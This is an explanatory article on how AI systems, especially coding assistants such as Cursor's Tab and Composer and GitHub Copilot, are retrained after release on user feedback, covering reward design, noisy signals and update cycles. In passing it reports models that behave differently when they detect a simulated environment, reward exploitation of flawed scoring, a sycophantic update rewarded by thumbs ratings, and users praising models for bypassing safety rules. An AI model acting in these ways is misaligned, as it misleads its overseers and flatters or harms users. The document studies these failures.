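# Learning from live use: how AI systems are trained on user feedback after release, and how this differs from testing before release

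## What learning from live use means

Learning from live use means training an AI model after its release on records of how people use it. In a code editor, for example, a model suggests in grey how the line might end while a programmer types, and she either presses a key to keep the suggestion or types on until it disappears. The editor can record which she did. Its maker can collect millions of these records and train the model on them, so that the next version makes more of the suggestions programmers keep and fewer of those they reject.

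Testing before release is the older and more familiar way to find out how good a model is. The developer gives a fixed version of the model a set of tasks and scores the results. Live use, which engineers call deployment, starts when people begin using the model for their own tasks. For most chatbots, training of that version ends at that point. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from Transformer, describes the most advanced models as frozen from the day of release, so their conversations with users don't change them.

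### Weights, checkpoints, rewards and feedback

The model behind the editor's suggestions is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. The network takes in the code around the cursor as a series of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to make the desired output more probable.

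A large model is trained in stages, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller or more specific set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. For a language model, learning from live use is a kind of fine-tuning. Training on the records from the editor adjusts weights that pre-training has already shaped on a great deal of code. The developer can save the weights at any point. Engineers call a saved version a checkpoint, and they can test it, release it, or go back to it if a later one turns out worse.

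Developers can train a model to imitate examples from usage records. If the programmer deletes a suggestion and writes her own line, the developer can train the model to produce her line in that place. The other common method is reinforcement learning, in which the developer assigns each output a number, called the reward, and training makes outputs with a high reward more likely. In the editor, a suggestion might get a reward of 1 if the programmer keeps it and 0 if she does not. This reward is an imperfect measure of whether the code is useful, because people sometimes accept a line and delete it a minute later.

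Some of these records contain explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a typed correction. Others contain only implicit feedback, which the developer infers from what the user does next, such as keeping, editing or ignoring the output. The code-hosting company GitHub now trains on both. Its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April 2026 it would use data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opt out. The data include the suggestions a user accepts or modifies, her thumbs ratings, the code around her cursor and the names of her files. Accepting a suggestion takes no extra effort, because she has to press the key anyway, but rating one does, and most people skip it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023)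 found that users of a public chatbot rated fewer than one in twenty of its messages over about three months.

### Four ways to run a released model

Suppose the editor suggests `print(error)`, and the programmer replaces it with `log_event(error)`, her team's own function for recording errors. The effect of her correction on later suggestions depends on how the company runs the model.

Her correction has almost no effect on a frozen model. Later suggestions in the same file may improve, because the correction is now part of the text that goes into the model. But in a new project the next morning, the model is as likely as ever to suggest `print(error)`. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this arrangement as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant,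 CodeBot, which repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections and has no information about software libraries released after its training. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer points out.

Many products therefore add stored notes to a frozen model. Software around the model saves a line such as "this team records errors with log_event" and inserts it into the input when it looks relevant. This changes the model's suggestions without changing its weights. Chatbot memory usually works this way, and so does document lookup, where the software searches a collection of files and adds what it finds to the user's question. An early public example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. It condensed what the user had just written into a short summary, such as "I have a black cat", and kept it for later turns (Shuster, Xu and colleagues,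 *BlenderBot 3*, 2022).

An engineer can read a model's notes and delete a bad one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that nobody can yet do this reliably with a harmful pattern in the weights. But space for notes is limited, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, where small models played two text-based puzzle games without being given the rules. The models wrote down lessons from each game and received them as input in the next. Success rates rose as the notes accumulated, then levelled off as the notes filled the available space. The researchers then trained each model to play without the notes as it had played with them. After this training, each model did better without notes than it had previously done with them. Lessons can therefore be stored as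 notes first and trained into the weights later.

OpenAI periodically retrains the model behind ChatGPT, or did when it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates, which it calls mainline updates, over the following year. For each update, engineers repeat the later part of training. They start with a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using reward signals, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The engineers test many small changes to this process separately, then combine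 the promising ones in a single new model.

That candidate then goes through checks that include standard sets of test questions, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version so that the company can compare it with the old one. Usage records are one of many inputs, and their share varies from update to update. The update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of process, the programmer's correction is pooled with a very large number of others. It may slightly change the next version for every user some weeks or months later, but one team's private function name will have almost no effect.

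Rapid updating shortens the same cycle to hours or a single night. Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies an overnight version for models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. During the day, the model attempts thirty tasks for a simulated user. A judge, which can be the model itself or a separate program that reads the user's reactions, decides which attempts are good enough to learn from, and the system trains on those at night. The original weights never change. All the learning goes into an adapter, a small set of additional weights that the system loads on top of the original ones each morning. The model's behavior can still change, because the adapter's weights help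 determine every output.

| Arrangement | What the programmer's correction affects | Do the weights change after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Only the text now in front of the model | No |
| Frozen model with notes | Stored text that software adds to later inputs | No |
| Periodic retraining | The training data for a later version | Yes, every few weeks or months |
| Rapid updating | The training data for a version due within hours or by morning | Yes, in the whole model or in an added part |

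Even when updates are rapid, the developer normally gathers a batch of records, trains on it, saves a checkpoint and releases that, so users are always working with a fixed version, even if only for an afternoon. The Oxford group's thought experiment goes further. CodeBot's weights change while programmers accept and reject its suggestions, with no separate release, so there is no obvious point at which to check the system.

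Product descriptions blur these distinctions. An assistant that "learns from you" may only keep notes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses the popular term "continual learning" for stored memory, agents that revise their own instructions, and changes to the weights.

### How learning differs from testing and monitoring

Testing before release measures a fixed version of a model without changing it. The model's weights are the same after ten thousand test questions as they were before. Learning from use changes the weights, so the model is no longer the one that was tested.

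When a government institute tests a model and reports on its dangers, the report describes what the public gets because the tested model and the released model are the same. Once the developer has trained the released model on a month of usage, the two differ. The findings still hold for the old checkpoint, but how far they hold for the new one depends on how much the update changed, and only a new measurement can establish that. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that keep learning.

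Even with frozen weights, though, a system can behave differently after release than it did in testing. Testers may have tried the editor with an empty memory, while a customer two months later has hundreds of notes in hers. Those notes are part of the editor's input, so its suggestions can differ from anything in the test report.

Monitoring is also separate from learning from live use, because it measures the released system but does not train it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines monitoring as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, of a system that is already in at least partial working operation. Rao, Keller and colleagues say it is needed because tests before release are mostly done in controlled settings, and because a model can respond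 differently to the same input on different occasions. Monitoring results may well shape the next version, but somebody has to decide on the change and make it.

The editor's maker can plot the daily share of accepted suggestions to monitor the model, or use the same clicks as rewards in training, so that the model learns from use. OpenAI has used thumbs ratings both as a measure in A/B tests and as a reward signal in the April 2025 update. Using a signal for both at once makes it a weaker measure, because a rise in acceptances after training on them shows that the training worked, but not whether the code improved.

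### History and current practice

Advertising and recommendation systems learned from use long before chatbots did. Google's *Ad Click Prediction* (2013) describes an online learning algorithm, one that updates as new data arrive, in a system that made billions of predictions a day on live traffic. Facebook's *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) found that handling data freshness well improved predictions slightly, and much less than choosing the right inputs. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* explains that the company trained its advertising models continuously because new ads and new users quickly made them stale. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that sent freshly trained weights to the live service every few minutes, on the reasoning that users'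 interests, unlike language, can change within minutes. Researchers had meanwhile tried learning from use in conversation. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding chatbot" that talked with paid crowdworkers and estimated how satisfied they were. When the estimate was high, the person's reply became an example to imitate; when it was low, the chatbot asked what it should have said instead. The researchers periodically retrained it on both kinds of answer. BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, collected feedback from the public, though Shuster and colleagues specified in a footnote that training would run in successive large batches, with no updating during conversation. A year later, Xu and colleagues reported that evaluators rated 94.4% of the retrained version's responses good, against 85.3% for the original, even though roughly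 30% of the people who had talked to BlenderBot 3 had sent toxic messages or tried to provoke it.

Learning from live use is now found in commercial products, especially code editors. GitHub first trained on the interactions of Microsoft's own employees, and programmers then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages. It later began training on its customers' data, but it still excludes data from business customers. Cursor still updates its model unusually often. Most other providers of language models release a new one only every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that models whose weights change while they are serving users were not yet in use at scale among the most capable systems.

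## How accepting, rejecting or ignoring an output becomes a training signal

Before a programmer's reaction to a suggestion can train a model, software has to record what she saw, stop waiting for a response at some point, and turn what she did into a label or a number. This process loses information. For example, a suggestion she disliked and one she never looked at can leave identical records.

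### From the Tab key to a reward

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a simple version of this process. RLinf is a software framework for reinforcement learning, and its developers used it to imitate Cursor's training method with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. When the programmer's cursor rests somewhere in a file, Continue sends the model the code before and after that point, and the model suggests code to go in between. If the programmer presses Tab, Continue reports `accepted=True`. If ten seconds pass without Tab, or she makes another edit, it reports `accepted=False`.

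When a coding assistant suggests `print(error)`, the training system receives the surrounding code, the suggested text and a true-or-false value for whether the user accepted it. The system converts that value into a reward, so nobody has to read the code and no second model has to estimate what the user thought of it.

The ten-second limit is a design choice, and it misclassifies some reactions. A programmer who studies a long suggestion for eleven seconds counts as rejecting it, and so does one who types the suggested line herself because she had already started.

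RLinf's developers didn't have enough real users to test the method, so they used a language model to score each completion from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's average score on 1,000 test samples from 4.532 to 6.897, above the average for a model from the same series about twenty times its size. This is evidence that the training software works when the scorer is always available and fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that clicks from busy programmers would have the same effect.

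Some code editors record more than two outcomes. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the programmer presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor, because these actions are more likely than continued typing to reflect annoyance. Programmers very often keep typing. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of how carefully people check suggested code, participants accepted an average of 18.4 suggestions and ignored 36.3. RLinf's rule would give each ignored suggestion the same label as one dismissed with Escape.

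### Why acceptance is not correctness

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites earlier research that found acceptance rates correlate strongly with how productive programmers feel. But a programmer can feel productive while accepting code that contains a bug.

Programmers often press Tab to accept a suggestion they intend to change. Participants in *To Tab or Not to Tab* modified accepted suggestions 17.7 times on average, almost as often as they accepted one. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) compared the output of Amazon's coding assistant with the code that programmers submitted in three tasks. Only 39%, 58% and 66% of the suggested lines appeared unedited in the submissions.

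GitHub therefore also counts "accepted and retained characters", the characters from accepted suggestions that are still in the file after a delay. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model built to suggest edits also took over completing lines for a random group of users. These users accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions than users who kept a separate completion model, and 18.99% fewer characters remained after thirty seconds. The two measures can also change by quite different amounts. GitHub's *The road to better completions* credits an earlier Copilot model with 20% more retained characters but only a 12% higher acceptance rate. A check after thirty seconds can detect suggestions that the programmer deletes at once, but not bugs that are discovered days later.

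Acceptance also depends on the person and the timing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share in the past and if more time had passed since the previous suggestion. A reward of 1 therefore partly reflects habit and timing. The editor's maker could compare each reaction with that person's usual acceptance rate, but a simple true or false doesn't include that comparison.

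Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on what she knows. A new team member who has never heard of `log_event` may well keep a suggested `print(error)`. She sees only one suggestion, not the others the model might have made, so pressing Tab means only that it looked better than typing the line herself. If she is in a hurry, she may not even read it. *To Tab or Not to Tab* tested for this by planting incorrect suggestions and counting how many people accepted them. An ordinary usage log has no planted errors, so careless and careful acceptances look the same in it.

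### How often people rate an output

A thumbs-down is much harder to confuse with a pause, but people rarely give one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant, or 0.16%. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users of a public tool that reviews research papers voted on 2.5% of its comments. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), students rated about 3% of the grammar comments they viewed. All these rates are low, but ranking them would mean little because they have different denominators (turns, sessions, comments).

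People report rating much more often than this. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, 115 of 526 respondents said they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down most times or every time they used it. Some may misremember, and people who answer surveys may be unusually willing to rate. Even people who rate once per visit would leave most messages unrated.

A low rating rate need not be a problem for a large product, since 0.6% of a million turns is still 6,000 ratings. A bigger concern is that users who leave ratings may differ from users who don't. Of 259 students who rated grammar comments, most did so only once, while ten heavy users gave a median of 18.5 ratings each. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varies. Likes made up 92% of the students' ratings, while the paper reviews received only about 1.4 upvotes per downvote.

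User ratings carry information about quality. When Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge BlenderBot 3's messages, the crowdworkers rated messages that users had liked as "good" more often than the rest, and messages that users had disliked much less often. But users can also approve of conversations that may not benefit them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude received above-average approval when they risked distorting users' beliefs or taking over their personal decisions.

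The design of the feedback tool also affects which reactions a company receives. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. The others almost always asked for negative feedback, but asked for positive feedback less often or in less detail. Next, 24 eBay employees each assessed the feedback tools in three of twelve products against eleven criteria, such as clear wording and an easy-to-find button. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype while imagining that an AI feature had gone wrong, for instance by producing something inaccurate or offensive.

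In this study of 13 eBay customers, participants readily used the thumbs buttons when an answer was merely unhelpful. When the problem seemed serious, some saw the thumbs as a simple vote and instead looked for a report option in a menu or expected to complain to the chatbot itself. A count of thumbs-down could therefore miss some of the worst failures. Participants also disagreed about whether they were rating one answer or the whole feature. Thumbs still did better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including five stars, and most participants liked having both a short list of reasons and a text box. The study can show ways people misunderstand a feedback button, but its sample is too small and narrow to measure how common those misunderstandings are.

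### Extracting feedback from conversations

People who never use the rating buttons often react in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of programmers' follow-up messages. It labeled about 8% of all turns as positive or negative, more than thirteen times the share with a rating. About seven in eight of these labeled turns were negative. The researchers had to fix the method once early on, because the model kept mistaking pasted error messages for anger.

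Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, had already tried to collect such reactions for training. They distinguished five kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and how to fix it, pointing out an error without a fix, asking for clarification, and praise. One of the researchers labelled 300 conversations from a public collection of chats with 25 language models. Filtering out offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback. The 101 cases of feedback included 37 rephrasings and only 9 instances of praise.

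They then gave the job to a language model. It marked 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 matched the human labels, so by that standard more than half of what it marked was wrong. It also missed 43 passages that humans had labeled as feedback. Some of the errors were debatable, and the researchers ran the model on the whole collection, which produced 173,859 examples. They fine-tuned three models on answers that had drawn praise, and a human evaluator preferred the new versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The original models had only been pre-trained, so some of the gain may have come from training on any chatbot answers, praised or not.

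Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, considered feedback a good way to understand users but found it noisy as training data. Feedback made up more than half of users' later messages in the 109 conversations they labelled turn by turn. But in many of the praised exchanges in the same public collection, users were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it for complying.

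Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once with only the original request, and fine-tuned small models on each set of rewrites. For one of these small models, using the complaints raised the score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 but lowered the score on a test of longer, more detailed requests from 27.97 to 23.38. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

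In a 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue that the fault lies in the scoring. They had two models revise answers to 1,000 real requests, with and without seeing the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it; the smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. They then took the cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, and asked another language model to choose between the two revisions. It chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

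The rates on real complaints are uncertain because human labellers agreed only weakly with the automatic judgements of whether a problem had been fixed. Agreement was strong in a parallel test with planted errors, where feedback also helped. These results are a good reason to distrust automatic judges that are given only the original request. They don't overturn the earlier result on detailed requests, because these experiments revised single answers, while Liu and colleagues trained models.

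In the 2026 experiments, only 47.9% of the complaints contained anything that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is describing her own diet, and a model that learned to make every pasta recipe vegan would be worse for most people. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into parts. In their example, a factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, a request for a kitchen analogy applies only where it fits, and the model learns nothing from an unrelated request for a poem.

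### Turning a written reaction into a number

Reinforcement learning needs a number, so a reply like "no, the other file" has to be converted into one. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this using WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% gave no verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the full set into five levels: rejection, correction, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. The researchers moved some neutral cases next to positive ones into the positive group, dropped the remaining neutral cases and numbered the other four levels 1 to 4. This left about 186,000 labelled answers.

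They used these to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how users would receive an answer. For any new answer it estimates three probabilities, and the score is

score = 1 + P(level above 1) + P(level above 2) + P(level above 3).

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, a little below "positive engagement". The larger of the two reward models was trained without any paid comparisons of answers. It did worse than most conventional reward models on one standard test, but better than all of them on the hardest part of another. This is evidence that feedback from conversations is usable despite its noise.

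A few wrong labels had a large effect. Users often complain when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers found and corrected the labels on about 572 such complaints. The correction raised the smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on cases where refusal was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, which the model should answer.

Hong and colleagues looked for signs of dissatisfaction in users' behaviour as well as their words. In 40,000 sessions, they found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased requests and 199 complaints. They also found 756 cases of "skimming", where the user sent the next message within thirty seconds and too soon to have properly read an answer of that length. Sharing an answer was too ambiguous to use as a sign, because people share both answers they like and answers they want to complain about.

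The table compares the main kinds of reaction.

| Reaction | How common | What it can reveal | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | Rare, from 0.16% to about 5% in the products above | Approval or disapproval, often without a reason | Who bothers to rate; how the button is designed |
| Acceptance | Available for every suggestion in an editor | The output looked worth keeping at the time | Habit, hurry, no alternative on screen |
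| Edit | Common in editors, less so in chat | Exactly what the user changed | Personal taste; a change of plan |
| Repeated or rephrased request | The commonest negative sign in Hong and colleagues' sessions | The first answer missed something | An unclear first request |
| Written complaint | Uncommon in the same sessions | Often the specific error | Anger at a correct refusal; personal preferences |
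| Silence or moving on | Very common | Very little | Satisfied users and those who gave up look alike |
| Later outcome, such as a failed test or a returned purchase | Varies by task and often missing | Whether the output worked | Delay; other causes in between |

### Discarding unclear reactions

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot to cancel all her upcoming flights may thank it even if it has left one booking in place, because it tells her the flights are cancelled and she can't see the airline's database. Something similar happened in a simulation by Kongsilp. The agent had not completed the cancellation, but the simulated customer closed with "C'est parfait. Merci pour votre aide" ("That's perfect. Thank you for your help"). The program that classified customers' reactions gave this the highest score, with 99% confidence. It had classified the reaction correctly, but across 292 such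 conversations, 20 of its 34 positive verdicts came after failed tasks.

Politeness causes a different kind of error. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, a customer who wanted loafers and got none thanked the assistant warmly for trying and said he would leave it for now. His message did contain a clue that he hadn't got what he wanted, but an earlier version of the program missed it and again gave the top score.

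The remedy is to abstain, which means learning nothing from a reaction that gives no clear verdict. Kongsilp's revised program first checks whether the message is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for trying and moving on without comment don't count. If the verdict is clear, the program chooses a score, but it still abstains if its confidence is too low. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8% for the earlier version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Kongsilp designed both the simulated shopper and the program's labelling guide, which included an example very like the failed loafer purchase, so the improvement with real customers could be smaller.

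Peng and colleagues abstained on a larger scale by telling their classifier to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong, then leaving out most of the neutral cases. RLinf's rule cannot abstain because it treats ten seconds of silence as a rejection. The editor's maker could treat Tab as acceptance and Escape as rejection, and discard everything else. That could remove more than half of the records, judging by the averages in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, where people ignored about twice as many suggestions as they accepted. The remaining records would come disproportionately from people who make their reactions plain. Discarding unclear reactions would also not help with the airline customer, whose thanks were clear.

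## How the model is updated from that signal

After assigning a number to each reaction, a developer still needs a rule for changing the model's weights. Cursor has published the main idea behind the rule it uses for Tab, the feature of its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The editor shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough in it.

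### Teaching the model when to show nothing

Often the code on the screen doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next, and any suggestion would only distract her. One solution is a separate filter that hides weak suggestions. According to Jackson and colleagues' post on Tab, Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022. It calculated a score from eleven inputs, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's engineers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing weak suggestions, so they designed the reward to also train its choice of whether to make a suggestion.

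In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Suppose `log_event(error)` has a 40% chance of acceptance. Showing it has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which is better than the 0 for showing nothing. If `print(error)` has a 10% chance, its expected reward is 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. If the model showed it a hundred times, ten acceptances would add 7.5 to the total reward and ninety rejections would subtract 22.5.

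The same calculation works for any threshold t. If acceptance earns 1 − t and rejection earns −t, the expected reward is

p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) = p − t,

so suggesting pays exactly when p is greater than t. A 15% threshold would need rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. Choosing t means deciding how annoying a bad suggestion is. At 25%, three rejections cancel out one acceptance. A reward of 1 for a kept suggestion and 0 for any other has a threshold of zero, so a model trained on it would have no reason ever to stay silent.

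The model does not receive the value of p. Jackson and colleagues presume that training leads it to form an internal estimate of p, or at least of whether p is above 25%. The reward they actually use also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the possibility that Tab will jump to another place in the code and suggest something there.

### The policy gradient

Cursor raises the average reward with a policy gradient method. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever determines the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is the Tab model, and its possible actions are all the suggestions it could show, plus showing nothing. The method rests on this formula:

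∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

- θ stands for all the model's weights.
- J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with those weights.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the quantity after the ∇ changes as that weight increases.
- s is the state, meaning the programmer's code and the position of her cursor.
- a is the action the model takes in that state.
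- π(a | s; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the reward, such as 0.75 or −0.25.
- E is the average over the states that come up and the actions the model takes in them.

The part after the dot gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward moves the weights in that direction after an acceptance and in the opposite direction after a rejection.

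The logarithm lets Cursor estimate the gradient from the suggestions it actually showed. In a given state, the average reward is the sum of π(a | s; θ) · R(s, a) over every possible action, and its gradient is the sum of R(s, a) · ∇π(a | s; θ). Cursor can't calculate that sum, because it would need to know how the programmer would have reacted to every suggestion the model could have made. But ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so the gradient is also the average of R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) over actions chosen with the model's own probabilities, as the suggestions it showed were.

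A toy model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the arithmetic. The model shows one fixed suggestion with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise stays silent. At θ = 0 this probability is one half, and ∇ log π is 0.5 for showing the suggestion and −0.5 for silence. Suppose the model shows the suggestion in ten of twenty requests, and programmers accept it once. The acceptance contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, the nine rejections contribute 9 × (−0.25) × 0.5 = −1.125, and the ten silences contribute nothing. The average over all twenty requests is −0.0375, so training lowers θ and the model shows the suggestion less often. If programmers had accepted four of the ten suggestions, the average would be +0.0375 and θ would rise.

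The one acceptance moved θ in the wrong direction, by three times as much as each rejection moved it back. If programmers accept this suggestion 10% of the time, about 7% of batches that show it ten times will contain three or more acceptances by chance. Training on one of those batches would make the model show this poor suggestion more often. Larger batches make this less likely.

### Why the data must come from the current model

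The formula averages over actions that the current model takes. As soon as Cursor updates the weights, its existing records come from the previous model. Suppose the old version suggested `log_event(error)` in one case in a hundred, and the new version suggests it in half. The old records then contain very few reactions to what is now the most common suggestion.

A developer can correct for this by weighting each old record by the new model's probability of the action divided by the old model's. In this example the weight is 0.5/0.01 = 50, so a handful of old clicks would dominate the update. The correction also requires the old model's probabilities, which public collections of conversations don't include (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*).

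Cursor gets fresh, on-policy data by releasing the new version. According to Jackson and colleagues, it takes an hour and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint and gather users' reactions for another update. At an average of 400 million requests a day, Cursor receives 25 to 33 million in that time, though many don't lead to a visible suggestion. A company with far fewer users could release just as often, but each batch would be much smaller and noisier.

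Data can also go stale when training doesn't involve users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions for Composer, the company's larger coding model. Some machines run the sessions while others update the weights, so the weights may change before a session ends. To keep the data from becoming too stale, the machines running a session can load new weights partway through. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, infrastructure engineer Dmytro Dzhulgakov says updates come every five to fifteen minutes and estimates that slightly stale data may lower training quality by a few percent. Waiting for every session to finish would leave half the hardware idle.

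Simulation also lets Cursor run the same task several times and compare the attempts, whereas in live use a programmer normally sees and reacts to one suggestion.

### What the Tab results measure

Cursor announced the retrained Tab model on 12 September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Together these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. In the same situations, the new one would make 79 and they would again accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The 30% starting rate is invented because Jackson and colleagues don't give the real one, but the accepted total stays nearly constant whatever the starting rate. The main gain was therefore fewer interruptions, which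 the reward was designed to produce and which helps programmers concentrate.

The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct, how long it was, or whether it saved time. Jackson and colleagues also don't report a randomised comparison of the two models, so some of the difference could come from changes in who was using the editor or what they used it for.

The acceptance rate can also rise while the tool contributes less code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports A/B tests of a separate filter that hid suggestions programmers were unlikely to want. Acceptance and cancellation rates both improved, but completions supplied a smaller share of the code. A company that judged its editor only by acceptance rate could keep raising the filter's threshold, improving the rate while the tool supplied less and less of the code.

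### The five-hour cycle of Composer

Composer works on longer tasks than Tab. A programmer asks for a change in words, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. In their later post on Composer, Jackson and colleagues describe one round of training from live use:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One round draws on billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.
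2. Cursor's servers turn these responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint on sets of test tasks, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant losses in performance.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

The whole round takes about five hours, so the data are fully or almost fully on-policy. Even so, the engineers find the signal noisy and need large batches to make progress. They warn that training on older data would also make it easier to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it helps.

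Cursor trains Composer mainly on simulated tasks, which can reproduce the programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that the model can also sometimes detect a simulated environment, and then behaves differently than it does in the product. Training on live use avoids both problems, but it lets the model earn reward by exploiting any flaw in how the company collects and scores responses.

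Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's edit remains in the code | +2.28% | Bugs nobody has noticed; edits nobody has reviewed |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Users who give up without complaining |
| Waiting time | −10.3% | Whether the answer was any good |

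An A/B test is stronger evidence than a comparison over time, because both groups use the product in the same period. But Jackson and colleagues publish no group sizes, margins of error or starting values, and they don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users had been dissatisfied in 10% of follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%. The changes seem more likely to be relative, since companies usually report such tests that way. If so, the first two measures improved only slightly.

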